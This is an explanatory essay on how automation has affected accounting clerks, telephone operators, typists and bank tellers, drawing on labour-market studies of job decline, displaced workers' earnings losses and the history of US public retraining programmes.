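Job titles may explain some of the rest. Someone who keeps the books for a family firm might tell an interviewer they are an accountant, while the firm's payroll lists them as a bookkeeper. If that happens often, household surveys should find more accountants and fewer clerks than employers report. The Bureau's count of clerks is indeed well above the census count. Bloomberg's starting figure for accountants probably also comes from a household survey, since it is well above the Bureau's count of jobs.

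The recent trend in accountants' employment depends heavily on the data series used. Fortune (2022) reported another Bloomberg count in which the number of employed accountants and auditors fell 17 percent from a peak in 2019 to 2021. In the Bureau's jobs series, accountants' jobs grew 9 percent between 2021 and 2024. Part of the 17 percent fall may be an artefact, because the government revised its occupational codes for data collected from 2019 onwards, and Handel warns that this can distort comparisons across that date.

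Even if the whole fall was real, it does not look like displacement, because companies were still trying to hire as many accountants as before while fewer students were choosing the subject. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter, in a paper on accounting education, found that accounting majors fell from 22 percent of undergraduate business graduates in 1990 to 14 percent in 2021, while finance majors rose from 10 to 16 percent. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that time-saving software may have contributed to the shortage.

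### Did the clerks become accountants?

The two figures do not track individual people, so they cannot show whether the 400,000 clerks moved up into the 600,000 new accounting jobs. There are good reasons to think that most did not.

First, most accounting jobs require a degree, so a clerk who had learned Lotus 1-2-3 at an evening class was still years of college away from most of them. The new accountants came largely from universities, where more than a fifth of business graduates in 1990 had majored in accounting.

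The comparison also covers 35 years, so a clerk who was 30 when VisiCalc appeared had reached normal retirement age by the time Planet Money made it. The number of clerks could therefore have fallen largely through attrition, which Handel notes firms often rely on, while students who had never been clerks filled the accounting jobs.

Some clerks did earn degrees and qualify as accountants, but others may have changed only their title. A bookkeeper whose software now does the posting, and who mostly prepares reports, may have become a "staff accountant" without any new schooling. A household survey would then count one fewer clerk and one more accountant.

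### The 98 percent forecast

People predicted the end of accountants long before the current wave of AI. Alan Sangster, an accounting historian at the University of Aberdeen, told AB magazine about writing in the late 1980s that machines would replace accountants. The threat then was expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists.

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the best-known forecast, gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98 percent probability of computerisation, accountants and auditors 94 percent, tax preparers 99 percent and payroll clerks 97 percent. Newspapers mostly reported its overall result, that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk.

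Frey and Osborne based the probabilities on expert opinion and a statistical model. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled the 70 occupations they felt most confident about, giving a 1 if the best computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all of the occupation's tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if it could not. They then described each occupation by nine O*NET scores for things they thought would be hard for computers, such as finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They fitted the model to the labels and scores, and used it to estimate a probability for all 702 occupations. The experts had labelled accountants as automatable but had not labelled clerks, so the clerks' 98 percent is the model's inference from nine scores, none of which measures knowledge of accounting.

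The 98 percent is therefore the probability the model assigned to clerks belonging in the "automatable" group, not the share of clerks who would lose their jobs or the share of their tasks that computers could do. When Frey and Osborne hid half of the labels, the model ranked an automatable occupation above a non-automatable one about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the model had learned the experts' opinions, which could still be wrong. The 47 percent is the share of workers in occupations that scored above 70 percent.

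Frey and Osborne also left out most of what decides how many people have jobs. They did not estimate how many jobs firms would automate, and they set aside wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They considered only substitution, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect, and not the productivity or reinstatement effects. Critics emphasized these omissions. ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank, pointed out that the United States had added 16 million jobs since 2013. This is good evidence against predictions of mass unemployment, which Frey and Osborne had not made.

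Osborne and Frey's 2013 paper suggests a pace of automation that can be compared with what happened. It describes high-risk occupations as automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", calls its probability scale a rough timeline, and places most office and administrative support workers in the first wave. Their 2018 defence, that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and had no bearing on the pace of automation, therefore goes a little too far.

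The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.8 million clerks' jobs and just under 1.3 million accountants' jobs in the United States in 2012. Its latest count of clerks, from 2025, is about 15 percent lower, while its 2024 count of accountants is nearly a quarter higher, even though the two occupations had almost the same score. The clerks' decline works out at about 12 percent a decade, only slightly faster than the 9 or 10 percent a decade in Autor and Thompson's data between 1980 and 2018.

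Handel's article makes a wider comparison, following 27 occupations that writers on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk. They include tax preparers but not bookkeeping clerks or accountants. The table shows some of Handel's employment figures beside Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation (2013) | Change in jobs, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% |
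| Tax preparers | 99% | −10% |
| Loan officers | 98% | −4% |
| Cashiers | 97% | +3% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 94% | +14% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | 61% | −21% |

The Bureau's researchers attribute the decline in telemarketers mostly to "do not call" lists and caller ID, so it is weak evidence for the forecast. The table is also only a partial test, because its decade starts five years before the forecast was made.

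Handel concludes that job loss has not generally sped up in the 27 occupations. For comparison, Handel treats the 47 percent as a fall in jobs over twenty years, which would mean losing a quarter of them every decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 percent of occupations, with 9 percent of jobs, shrank that fast. Frey and Osborne reject this reading of the 47 percent, so the comparison counts against the popular version of their forecast more than against their paper.

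A more serious problem for the paper is that people in the same occupation do different work. Later studies that used data on individual workers put the share of jobs at high risk at 9 and 14 percent. Osborne and Frey replied that the tasks of truck drivers, for example, hardly differ from one driver to the next. That argument fits accountants poorly because, as Handel points out, software might replace an accountant who mainly prepares tax returns and leave one who does other work unaffected.

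None of this disproves Frey and Osborne's 98 percent as a claim about what computers could do. Their "decade or two" runs until 2033, and since 2022 software has become much better at clerks' work than it was when Handel's data end.

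## What happened to telephone operators, typists and bank tellers?

Telephone operators, typists and bank tellers had no say in the machines that changed their work and could not have built them. That puts them closer to the wholesaler's clerk than to accountants, who could at least buy the spreadsheet for themselves. Economists have also traced individual women who worked as operators over ten years, so we can examine whether they were worse off as well as whether the number of operators fell.

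### Telephone operators

In 1920, a person making a phone call gave the number to an operator, who connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Nearly all operators were young white women, and many saw the job as a step up from factory work. AT&T, which dominated the telephone network, was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up about half its workforce.

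The dial telephone let customers connect local calls themselves by sending pulses that moved switches at the exchange. AT&T's subsidiaries converted their exchanges one city at a time, and Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the staggered dates to measure how the dial affected workers. The mill town of Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Comparing such cities separates the effect of the dial from other changes in women's work at the time.

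Population was the best predictor of how early phone companies automated in a city, because connecting calls by hand became much harder as networks grew. Feigenbaum and Gross controlled for population when they compared cities, which makes it less likely that their results reflect companies automating mainly where other jobs were plentiful. They took the dates of automation from AT&T's archives and from more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Of roughly 2,850 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 had automated by 1940.

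Individual operators were harder to follow, because most women changed their surnames when they married and a search for the same name in the next census would miss them. Feigenbaum and Gross relied instead on family trees that users of the genealogy site FamilySearch had linked to census records. This let them trace about 27,500 operators, roughly one in six, from one census to the next. They weighted the sample to make it more representative and compared each operator with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood.

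AT&T memos put operator turnover at up to 40 percent a year, so most operators would have left the job within ten years anyway. The switch to dialling reduced an operator's chance of holding the same job ten years later by 8 percentage points, or about a third. Women over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all, while the effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain.

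Few of the displaced women found other jobs at the phone company or on private switchboards. Those still working were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would have had without automation, and they were 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. These figures use each occupation's typical pay in 1940, so they miss pay cuts within an occupation. They also miss periods of unemployment between censuses, which were ten years apart. A 1933 government survey of 78 displaced operators found that 51 were working a year after losing their jobs, 18 of them for the phone company again, but many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

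The next generation of young women did better. After a city switched, the number of young operators fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 percent, but the share of young women with jobs did not measurably fall. For every 1,000 young women in work, about 15 fewer were operators, while about 8 more worked in restaurants and 5 more were typists or secretaries. Restaurant work paid less, so the typical pay of the occupations that young women entered fell by about 1 percent, and by about 2 percent for those aged 16 to 20. The estimated change in employment is close to zero, but its 95 percent confidence interval includes a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs.

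Feigenbaum and Gross think other employers found new uses for the workers whom the phone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Medical stenographer, for example, was a new job title in this period for someone who took notes for doctors. Cheaper phone calls did not create these jobs, because phone companies typically raised their rates when they switched to dialling. Dialling also saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. The growth depended on other employers having money to spend, and young women's employment did fall after the switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest.

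Operators still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies. This work was more complex, and the companies gave it to experienced staff. Young white women born in the United States fell from 68 percent of the phone industry's operators in 1920 to 28 percent in 1940. The dial also created jobs for technicians who maintained the equipment, but nearly all went to men. An operator who had taught herself how the switches worked would have gained little, because the phone company did not see her as a candidate for these jobs.

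This history means that long experience can either help or hurt accounting clerks. If the wholesaler keeps three of its five clerks to settle disputes, it will probably keep the ones who know the suppliers. But a 50-year-old clerk who is laid off loses more than a 22-year-old who would have applied for the job and now works somewhere else.

### Typists and secretaries

Typing, one of the jobs that absorbed would-be operators, was fairly new work at the time. Before 1910 the US census counted all office workers as "clerks and copyists", according to *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*. Later, word processors let managers type and correct their own letters. The United States now has only 40,400 people working as word processors and typists, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations*, and the agency projects that a third of those jobs will be gone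 by 2035.

Secretaries typed too, but they also kept diaries, answered phones and organised offices. There were still 3.45 million secretaries and administrative assistants in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*. Their work has shrunk too, and the Daily Herald, drawing on one of the Bureau's economists, reports that word processing, speech-to-text transcription and scheduling apps contributed to the decline.

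The US government counts bank tellers, secretaries and accounting clerks as office and administrative support workers. In 1950 these workers held fewer than 12 in every 100 US jobs. Their share peaked at around 17 in 100 by 1980 and was back at its 1950s level by 2019, according to *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

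In *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, Dillender and Forsythe (2022) studied 8 million online job advertisements for office support work, posted in 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. They recorded the software requirements in each advertisement and grouped similar products, so that Excel and Quattro Pro both counted as spreadsheets. About a million of the advertisements from 2007 and 2010 had no software requirements. They looked at what the same employers asked for once they began to require software.

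When employers added software to an advertisement for a secretary, they also asked for more education, and the education requirements kept rising for two years. They listed a wider range of duties, including some that usually belonged to higher-skilled office staff. The old duties remained, according to the Upjohn Institute, a labour research organisation that published an earlier version of the paper.

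The software may not explain all of this. Employers had already begun asking for more education in the years before they asked for the software, so both changes may partly have had another cause, such as the weak job market after 2008, when employers could be choosier. Advertisements also show only what employers want from new staff, not whom they hired or what happened to the secretaries who already worked there.

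Dillender and Forsythe then compared local labour markets. Office support staff might use more software in an area because its economy is booming, so they used national trends in software use to predict each area's adoption. Where use was higher by one standard deviation (a typical gap between areas), office support employment was about 1 percentage point lower, and college graduates in office support jobs earned over 3 percent more. Total employment rose, but the gains went mainly to women with college degrees. The NBER summary describes the effect on local wages and employment as modestly positive, but Dillender and Forsythe also report negative "spillovers", with pay falling for workers with and without degrees. They suggest that office support staff took over tasks from other occupations.

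This matters for the wholesaler's clerk, who probably has some college education but no degree. The clerk may learn the new matching program at work and keep the job for years. If the wholesaler later closes, other firms may require both knowledge of the program and a bachelor's degree for the same job. A short software course would meet only the first requirement.

### Bank tellers

Bank tellers are the standard example of workers who survived automation. Bessen collected the figures behind this example from "an array of scattered sources" (Conversable Economist blog, 2015). Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States grew from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to the economics blog Econlife (2015).

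*Tellers, toil and technology* (Bessen, 2015) explains that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run. In the average urban market, a branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, according to a passage from the paper reprinted by the investment firm Finch Capital. Banks used the savings to open more branches and compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent.

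These numbers do not quite support the popular claim that cash machines created teller jobs. A city with 100 branches and 20 tellers in each would have 2,000 tellers. With 143 branches and 13 tellers in each, it would have 1,859, or 7 percent fewer. Branches would have had to increase by 54 percent to keep all the tellers employed. The rise in the national count must have come from something else, perhaps smaller towns or the difference in dates. Total US employment also grew by about a quarter between 1985 and 2002, so tellers' share of all jobs fell.

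Banks also opened new branches because, in the same decades, states and then Congress lifted laws that had limited where they could open them. Some of these branches would have opened without cash machines, and might then have needed 20 tellers each. Cheaper branches clearly offset some of the loss of teller jobs, but the two rising trends don't show how much.

According to Fortune (2026), tellers also spent less time counting out cash and more time dealing with customers, and banks hired more loan officers, personal bankers and fraud specialists. A teller who was good with people could gain from this, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics says loan officers typically need a bachelor's degree, while tellers need only a high school diploma.

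Around 2010, customers began to do their banking on their phones. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run while still bringing people to the bank, but phones that could deposit cheques gave customers less reason to visit. The number of US branches is now falling quickly after nearly half a century of growth, according to Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, and the number of teller jobs has fallen too.

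Estimates of how many bank teller jobs have been lost since 2010 vary. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline at nearly 30 percent, to a little over 340,000 jobs, which implies about 485,000 in 2010. The University of Michigan's technology policy programme gives a 2010 figure of about 600,000, which would make the decline more than 40 percent. Job advertisements for tellers fell by almost two-thirds, much more than employment did, so would-be tellers seem to have lost more opportunities than existing tellers.

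The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* profile lists 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects another 13 percent decline by 2035. The Bureau expects fewer branches and fewer tellers in each, partly because video kiosks will let one teller serve customers at several locations. It still projects about 26,800 openings a year as people leave the occupation.

Tellers' jobs had survived three decades of cash machines by 2009, but that did not make them safe from banking by phone. Accounting clerks could make a similar mistake by assuming that if their jobs survive matching software, they are safe from later technology. The wholesaler's program is like a cash machine because it handles invoices faster but still leaves the office with invoices to handle. The equivalent of phone banking would be a shared ordering system in which the supplier's bill and the wholesaler's order are the same electronic record.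 Nobody would need to match them, and most disputes about mistyped prices would disappear, so clerks who kept their jobs under the matching software by settling those disputes would no longer be safe.

There is also less reason to expect an equivalent of the new bank branches. Banks wanted more branches because each one could win customers from a rival, but a wholesaler gains nothing from a second accounts department. Accounting firms that sell bookkeeping to small businesses are a closer parallel, since a lower price might bring in cafés and shops that now keep their receipts in a box. That again depends on the elasticity of demand.

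### Where accounting clerks fit

The table compares how the technology changed each occupation.

| | Telephone operators | Typists and secretaries | Bank tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes in each city, about 60 years nationwide | Gradual, over decades | Roughly stable for 30 years, then a steep fall |
| Work automated | Nearly all local calls | Most of a typist's job, part of a secretary's | Routine cash handling, then the branch visit itself |
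| Demand | More calls, but machines connected them | Less typing, wider duties for secretaries | More branches until about 2010, then fewer |
| Who got the remaining work | Experienced operators | Applicants with more education | Tellers who could also advise and sell, with few new openings |

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how AT&T took nearly a century to automate its operators' work, although inventors had developed mechanical switching by the 1880s. The number of operators in the phone industry kept growing until at least 1930, when there were about 182,000, because the network was expanding faster than the dial could spread. But when a company converted a city, it cut the wires to the old switchboard in a few minutes, and the local operators' jobs ended.

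The Bureau of Labor Statistics relies on this slow national pace when it says that technology tends to change occupations gradually. Its forecasts give some support. The bureau expected scanning, voice recognition and electronic business to reduce demand for typists, most secretaries and telephone operators by 2012 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2004). All three are still on its lists of declining occupations 22 years after that forecast.

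Accounting software can spread faster than automatic telephone switching did. The phone company needed two or three years to convert a city, because it had to install equipment, get approval from regulators, give every customer a new telephone and print new directories. A wholesaler that already keeps its books in the cloud can add a matching program without any of this. It still has to clean up its supplier records and learn to trust the results, but this takes less time, and a software vendor can reach thousands of offices at once.

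How much of a job a technology can do may matter more than how well the job pays. The figures below come mostly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*.

| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Projected change by 2035 | Median pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | 3,500 | −27.6% | $41,740 |
| Word processors and typists | 40,400 | −34.4% | $49,280 |
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | −25.5% | $41,340 |
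| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 159,600 | −15.9% | $58,260 |
| Bank tellers | 339,200 | −13.2% | $43,030 |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 1,889,800 | −6.0% | $47,540 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | −5.6% | $50,670 |

Payroll clerks earn about $7,600 more than accounting clerks, but the Bureau expects their occupation to shrink almost three times as fast. This is probably because payroll clerks mostly repeat one procedure each pay period, much as typists did repetitive work, while accounting clerks have more varied tasks. These are projections, though, and the gap between them partly reflects the Bureau's judgement about which jobs software can take over.

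"Accounting clerk" also covers a range of jobs. In a company with a large accounts-payable department, one person may match invoices all day, a job nearly as narrow as an operator's. At the plumbing-parts wholesaler, the same title includes disputes, payroll and phone calls about overdue bills. Software that barely changes the wholesaler's office could eliminate the larger company's whole department. If that company keeps anyone, beginners will probably have the least chance of a job, judging by what happened to the operators.

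## How much do workers lose when their occupation shrinks?

Workers usually lose far more when an employer dismisses them than when their occupation shrinks because employers leave posts empty.

### Why a layoff costs more than a slow decline

Enough clerks leave the occupation each year that employers could achieve the whole decline projected by the Bureau of Labor Statistics without layoffs, by leaving roughly 6 percent of the vacated posts empty. If the work seems to be declining, the remaining clerks can look for other jobs while still employed and turn down bad offers.

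A clerk dismissed by the wholesaler has to look for work immediately while living on savings or benefits, and may take the first job that comes up. Knowing which of the wholesaler's suppliers bills twice won't help the clerk at a dental practice. If a large company dismisses 200 clerks on the same day, they also compete with one another for the few vacancies in town.

Economists' usual benchmark for the cost of a mass layoff to workers is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993). It covers people in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same firm for at least six years and left when it cut much of its staff, mostly in the early 1980s. Years later, they were earning about 25 percent less a year than they otherwise would have, based on a comparison with similar long-serving workers who kept their jobs. The losses were large even for people who found new jobs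 at similar firms.

### Careers in declining occupations

Far fewer people lose that much when an occupation declines slowly. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed 877,324 Swedish workers, aged 25 to 36 in 1985, until 2013. It counted an occupation as declining if its US employment fell by more than 25 percent between the 1986 and 2018 editions of a US government careers handbook, as happened with typists and office telephone operators. About 13 percent of Swedish employees worked in declining occupations in 1985, and employment in those occupations then fell behind that in comparable ones by between a fifth and a third.

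Workers who started in a declining occupation earned about 5 percent less over the next 28 years, and spent about six months less in work, than people of the same sex, age, education, county and starting pay. When Edin and colleagues compared them only with people in similar occupations and industries, the loss fell to about 2 percent of earnings and two months of work. The first estimate may include differences that would have arisen without the decline. The second may be too low because the occupations compared differed less in how much they grew or shrank.

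The losses were small partly because most people changed occupations anyway. Only 29 percent of the whole group still worked in their 1985 occupation in 2013. Starting in a declining occupation cut the chance of staying by 4.5 to 11 percentage points. People who stayed fared no worse, on average, than those who left. When many people leave a shrinking occupation, employers have fewer candidates, which probably helped hold up the pay of those who remained.

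These losses are relative to other workers, who probably gained from the same technology through higher demand and rising incomes, so the absolute losses were probably smaller. But people leaving a declining occupation may have crowded into neighbouring ones and held down pay there, which would make the measured loss too small. Dropping groups that contained both declining and non-declining occupations raised the estimates only slightly, to between 3 and 6 percent.

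Sweden has strong unions and spends heavily on helping people find new work, but Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in the United States, using less precise data. In Sweden, the gap in annual earnings between workers in shrinking occupations and other workers widened during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s. A clerk can leave a shrinking occupation without losing much income when other employers are hiring, but not when they are also cutting staff.

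### When an employer automates

The case of the wholesaler that buys a matching program falls between a mass layoff and the slow national decline of an occupation. The firm stays open and keeps most of its staff, but some jobs change or disappear within a few years.

Dutch firms record what they spend on outside automation services, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service, as a separate item in their accounts. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) uses this item for 35,567 firms between 2000 and 2016. Most of these firms spent little in a typical year, and some had one year of very high spending. The paper counts that year as an *automation event* if automation's share of the firm's costs was at least three times its average in other years. A firm that normally spends 0.3 percent of its costs on automation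 would need to spend at least 0.9 percent to qualify. About 29 percent of the firms had an automation event.

Bessen and colleagues matched workers at automating firms with workers in the same industry who had similar past pay and whose firms automated at least five years later. They looked mainly at people who had worked for their firm for at least three years. Workers at firms that never automated would have been a misleading comparison, because firms that automated were already adding staff about 2 percentage points a year faster.

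Workers began leaving the automating firms faster, but not all at once. In the fifth year, counting the year of the event as the first, 12.5 percent of those still at the firm left, compared with 8.8 percent in the comparison group. Over the five years they spent about 13 more days out of work. The average loss was about 1 percent of a year's pay in the first year and 3 percent in the fifth, and totaled 10 percent of one year's pay, or around €4,000. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15 percent of the loss. The total is 9 percent in the published version, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025). The full loss is higher, because the annual loss was still growing when the five years ended.

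Bessen and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to days without work, since daily pay did not measurably fall for people who had jobs. But thirteen lost days are only about 5 percent of a year's working days, so they may explain only about half of the loss. A fall of around 1 percent in daily pay would account for the rest and could be too small for the study to detect.

The records don't show occupations, so it's unclear how many of these workers were clerks. But offices are well represented. Firms in professional, scientific and technical services, the sector that includes accounting firms, spent a larger share of their costs on automation than firms in any other sector.

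### Why the estimates are so far apart

The last column of this table applies each percentage to the median US clerk's pay of $50,670, so that the three results are on the same scale. These figures are illustrative, since none of the studies measured American clerks.

| Situation | Whose losses | Compared with | Average loss | For a clerk, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass layoff, Pennsylvania | Long-serving workers who left shrinking firms | Long-serving workers who kept their jobs | 25% of pay a year | $12,700 |
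| Employer automates, Netherlands | All long-serving workers, including those who stayed | Similar workers whose firms automated later | 9% of one year's pay over 5 years | $900 |
| Occupation declines, Sweden | Everyone who started in the occupation | Similar workers in other occupations | 2–5% of earnings over 28 years | $1,000–$2,500 |

Much of the gap arises because the layoff figure counts only people who left, whereas the other two average the losses over everyone who might have been affected, most of whom lost little or nothing. A 2 percent average could mean that everybody lost 2 percent, or that 8 percent of workers lost 25 percent and the rest lost nothing. The second possibility is much more worrying for a worker deciding how much to save.

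How much workers lose also depends on how quickly they are displaced. In *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of their paper, Bessen and colleagues concluded that automation displaces workers more gradually than mass layoffs do, and displaces far fewer of them. The automation events did not measurably lower people's later pay, but other researchers using the same Dutch records found that mass layoffs did, so differences between countries can't fully explain the contrast.

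The estimates also differ because the studies use different comparison groups. The Pennsylvania workers' earnings were compared with those of people who kept their jobs throughout, which overstates the losses because many workers would have lost a job at some point anyway. Workers in the Dutch comparison group could lose or change jobs for other reasons, so their earnings better reflect what would have happened without the event.

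All three figures leave out people who never got the job. If the wholesaler leaves two vacant posts unfilled, a school leaver who would have applied for one of them may start work somewhere that pays less, and that loss won't appear in any study of existing clerks. Young women suffered this kind of loss after phone companies stopped hiring operators.

### Does a lack of computer skills cause the loss?

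Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, come closest to testing whether a lack of technical skills hurts displaced workers. They used a database of nearly all US online job advertisements to measure how much more often employers asked for computer or software skills in each occupation in 2017 than in 2007. They combined this with US survey data on what people earned before and after losing jobs through plant closures, abolished positions or lack of work.

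They conclude that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. If the average displaced worker lost $10,000 a year, about $4,500 would be due to technology. The 45 percent is a share of the lost earnings, not of the layoffs. The people in the survey lost their jobs for all kinds of reasons, and technology made their earnings fall further.

Suppose the wholesaler goes bankrupt and a clerk who has always used its old ledger program looks for a new job. Most openings for clerks now require experience with newer systems. The clerk can't get one and takes a lower-paid job as a receptionist, where the old skills are still good enough. The clerk's skills had been falling behind for years, but the wholesaler's wages had not reflected this.

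Results in the paper's *Online Appendix* (Braxton and Taska, 2022) fit this account. A typical increase in an occupation's exposure (one standard deviation) made displaced workers 14.6 percentage points more likely to move to a lower-paying occupation. Overall, about a third of displaced workers made such a move. Nearly 80 percent of those who switched out of the most exposed occupations went to one with lower computer requirements, compared with 30 percent of those who switched out of the least exposed. More exposed workers took no longer to find a job, and even those who found one within seven weeks lost more pay. Their skills therefore probably went out of date before the layoff, not while they were unemployed.

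This matters for accounting clerks because financial clerks, a group that also includes payroll clerks and bank tellers, had one of the ten largest increases in computer requirements of any occupational group.

Exposure did not make a layoff more likely, and occupations with large increases in software requirements neither grew nor shrank on average. This agrees with a separate Dutch result from Bessen and colleagues, who ran the same analysis on years when firms spent unusually large amounts on computer hardware (their figures left out software) and found no loss of earnings for existing staff. New office technology seems able to leave people in their jobs for years and still make it much more expensive to lose one.

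The study doesn't show that clerks should learn to program. Most of the skills in these advertisements involve using software, such as a spreadsheet or an accounting package, and few clerks' jobs require writing it. The evidence that workers lacked the new skills is also indirect, because the study measures how an occupation's requirements changed and infers what workers could do from where they went next. A direct test would compare two clerks from the same bankrupt wholesaler, one who knew the new systems and one who didn't.

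Software may not be the main skill that displaced workers lack. A clerk who knows the new program may still struggle to get a job that now consists mostly of investigating discrepancies if she has never done that work. Braxton and Taska found that a typical increase in software requirements went with earnings about 3.5 percent lower after job loss, while a typical increase in a broader measure, which counted changes in every kind of skill, went with earnings about 5 percent lower. Rising demand for cognitive skills such as analysis and problem-solving also went with larger losses, though the evidence was weaker. Rising demand for social or manual skills did not.

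The economist Sarah Bana has found that workers who lose their jobs tend to fare worse when demand for their occupation is falling.

### Who loses most

Older workers generally lose more when their employer automates. In the Dutch study, they were more likely than younger colleagues to retire early, and automation raised the share of long-serving staff in early retirement by 0.3 percentage points, from about 1.7 percent. In Sweden, people aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost up to eight months of work, about half of it through earlier retirement. Those aged 49 or older lost less, probably because many retired before their occupations had shrunk much.

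In the Netherlands, people with less than three years at the firm had no measurable loss of income, perhaps because they had less knowledge tied to the old way of working. Firms may also have hired them with the new technology in mind, so this result is weak evidence about whether young workers in general are safe.

Schooling gives limited protection against these losses. The published Dutch study found larger losses among workers with a middle level of education, roughly the level most clerks would have. Braxton and Taska found that the penalty for rising computer requirements was nearly identical for people with at least 14 years of schooling and for those with less. A clerk who finished a two-year college course in 1995 may still be unable to use the software of 2017. The penalty was also nearly identical for people under and over 45, and for men and women.

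Prior pay makes the biggest difference to how much workers lose. In Sweden, workers who started in the bottom third of earners in their occupation lost 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and more than a year of work over 28 years, while those in the top third lost little or nothing. The ranking uses annual earnings, so it puts part-time workers lower. The pattern held when Edin and colleagues adjusted the ranking for sex, age and county.

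Simple economic theory predicts the reverse, which Edin and colleagues illustrate with typists and cashiers. If anybody could switch jobs freely, the best typists would lose most when typing declined, because few of them would also be among the best cashiers, while the worst typists would lose little by becoming cashiers. To match the Swedish data, Edin and colleagues had to assume that finding a new job takes time, and takes longest for people who would be less productive in it. The lowest-paid typists are then the least able to leave, and they spend the longest looking for another job if they lose theirs.

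In an accounting office, the average loss is therefore a poor estimate of what the lowest-paid clerk would lose, and that clerk may well be the one who mostly matches invoices.

High pay offers less protection when a technology changes a job without replacing the worker. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) linked patents to records of individual workers. Technologies that save labour predicted lower earnings and more job losses for all workers. Technologies that help people do their work mainly predicted losses for older or highly paid workers, even though the occupation as a whole gained jobs and pay. The paper's explanation is that some skills are specific to one generation of tools. For example, a senior clerk may earn extra as the only person in the office who understands the old ledger system, and loses that advantage when the employer installs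 a new one that everyone has to learn from scratch.

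## How well has public retraining worked?

Since 1962, the US government has paid for courses that teach new skills to workers whose old ones have lost their value. Economists have disagreed about the results for almost as long, with estimates of the effect on earnings ranging from a small loss to a gain of about a third. Much of the spread comes from differences in how long the courses lasted and how the researchers made their comparisons.

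### How a law about automation became a law about poverty

In the late 1950s unemployment stayed high after each recession ended, and many Americans blamed automation. Kremen's *MDTA*, a Department of Labor history, reports that Walter Buckingham, who ran a school of industrial management, argued at congressional hearings that automation would mostly hurt people whom firms never hired, not people they fired.

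President Kennedy signed the Manpower Development and Training Act (*Public Law 87-415*) on March 15, 1962. The act required the Labor Secretary to spread information on how to prevent "undesirable manpower effects from automation", and it offered unemployed people up to 52 weeks of training. Its sponsors intended it for experienced workers. An early bill by Senator Joseph Clark of Pennsylvania, where unemployment was 10 percent, covered only heads of families over 30 who had worked for at least five years.

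The people who applied were often quite different. The economist Eli Ginzberg (1996), who chaired the programme's advisory committee, recalls in *MDTA and CETA* that within a year the department's researchers had noticed that many applicants had little schooling. As unemployment fell below 4 percent, the programme turned from displaced workers to people who struggled to get any job. Almost half its budget went on living allowances. The average trainee got 22 weeks of training, which Ginzberg considers far too little even for an entry-level job.

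Men mostly trained as machinists, mechanics and welders, and women for clerical jobs, according to *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training* (Mullin, 2022). The law behind this training grew out of fear of automation, but many of the women learned office work that computers later took over.

Congress has replaced the act several times. A 1973 law moved much of the money to cities and counties and paid for public jobs. Its 1982 successor cut spending and gave local businesses more say. The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 set up one-stop job centres and gave people vouchers for courses they chose, and the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 kept most of that system. Federal spending on employment and training fell from over 0.4 percent of GDP in the 1970s to about 0.1 percent in the 2010s. In 2017 it came to $87 per US worker.

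### Why simple comparisons mislead

Dismissed clerks choose whether to take a course, and whatever drives that choice may also affect what they earn later. Suppose a large company dismisses 200 clerks. Half could soon earn $45,000 elsewhere and the other half only $25,000. A college offers them a course that teaches nothing useful. Most of the clerks with good prospects take a job straight away, so the 100 who enrol include 30 with good prospects and 70 with poor ones. Afterwards, the clerks who enrolled earn $31,000 on average and the others earn $39,000. The course seems to have cut earnings by $8,000, but the whole difference comes from which clerks enrolled.

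Comparing the same people before and after the course gives the opposite error. If the enrolled clerks earned $12,000 in the year of the layoff because their pay stopped in the spring, the college can truthfully report that its students' earnings rose by $19,000.

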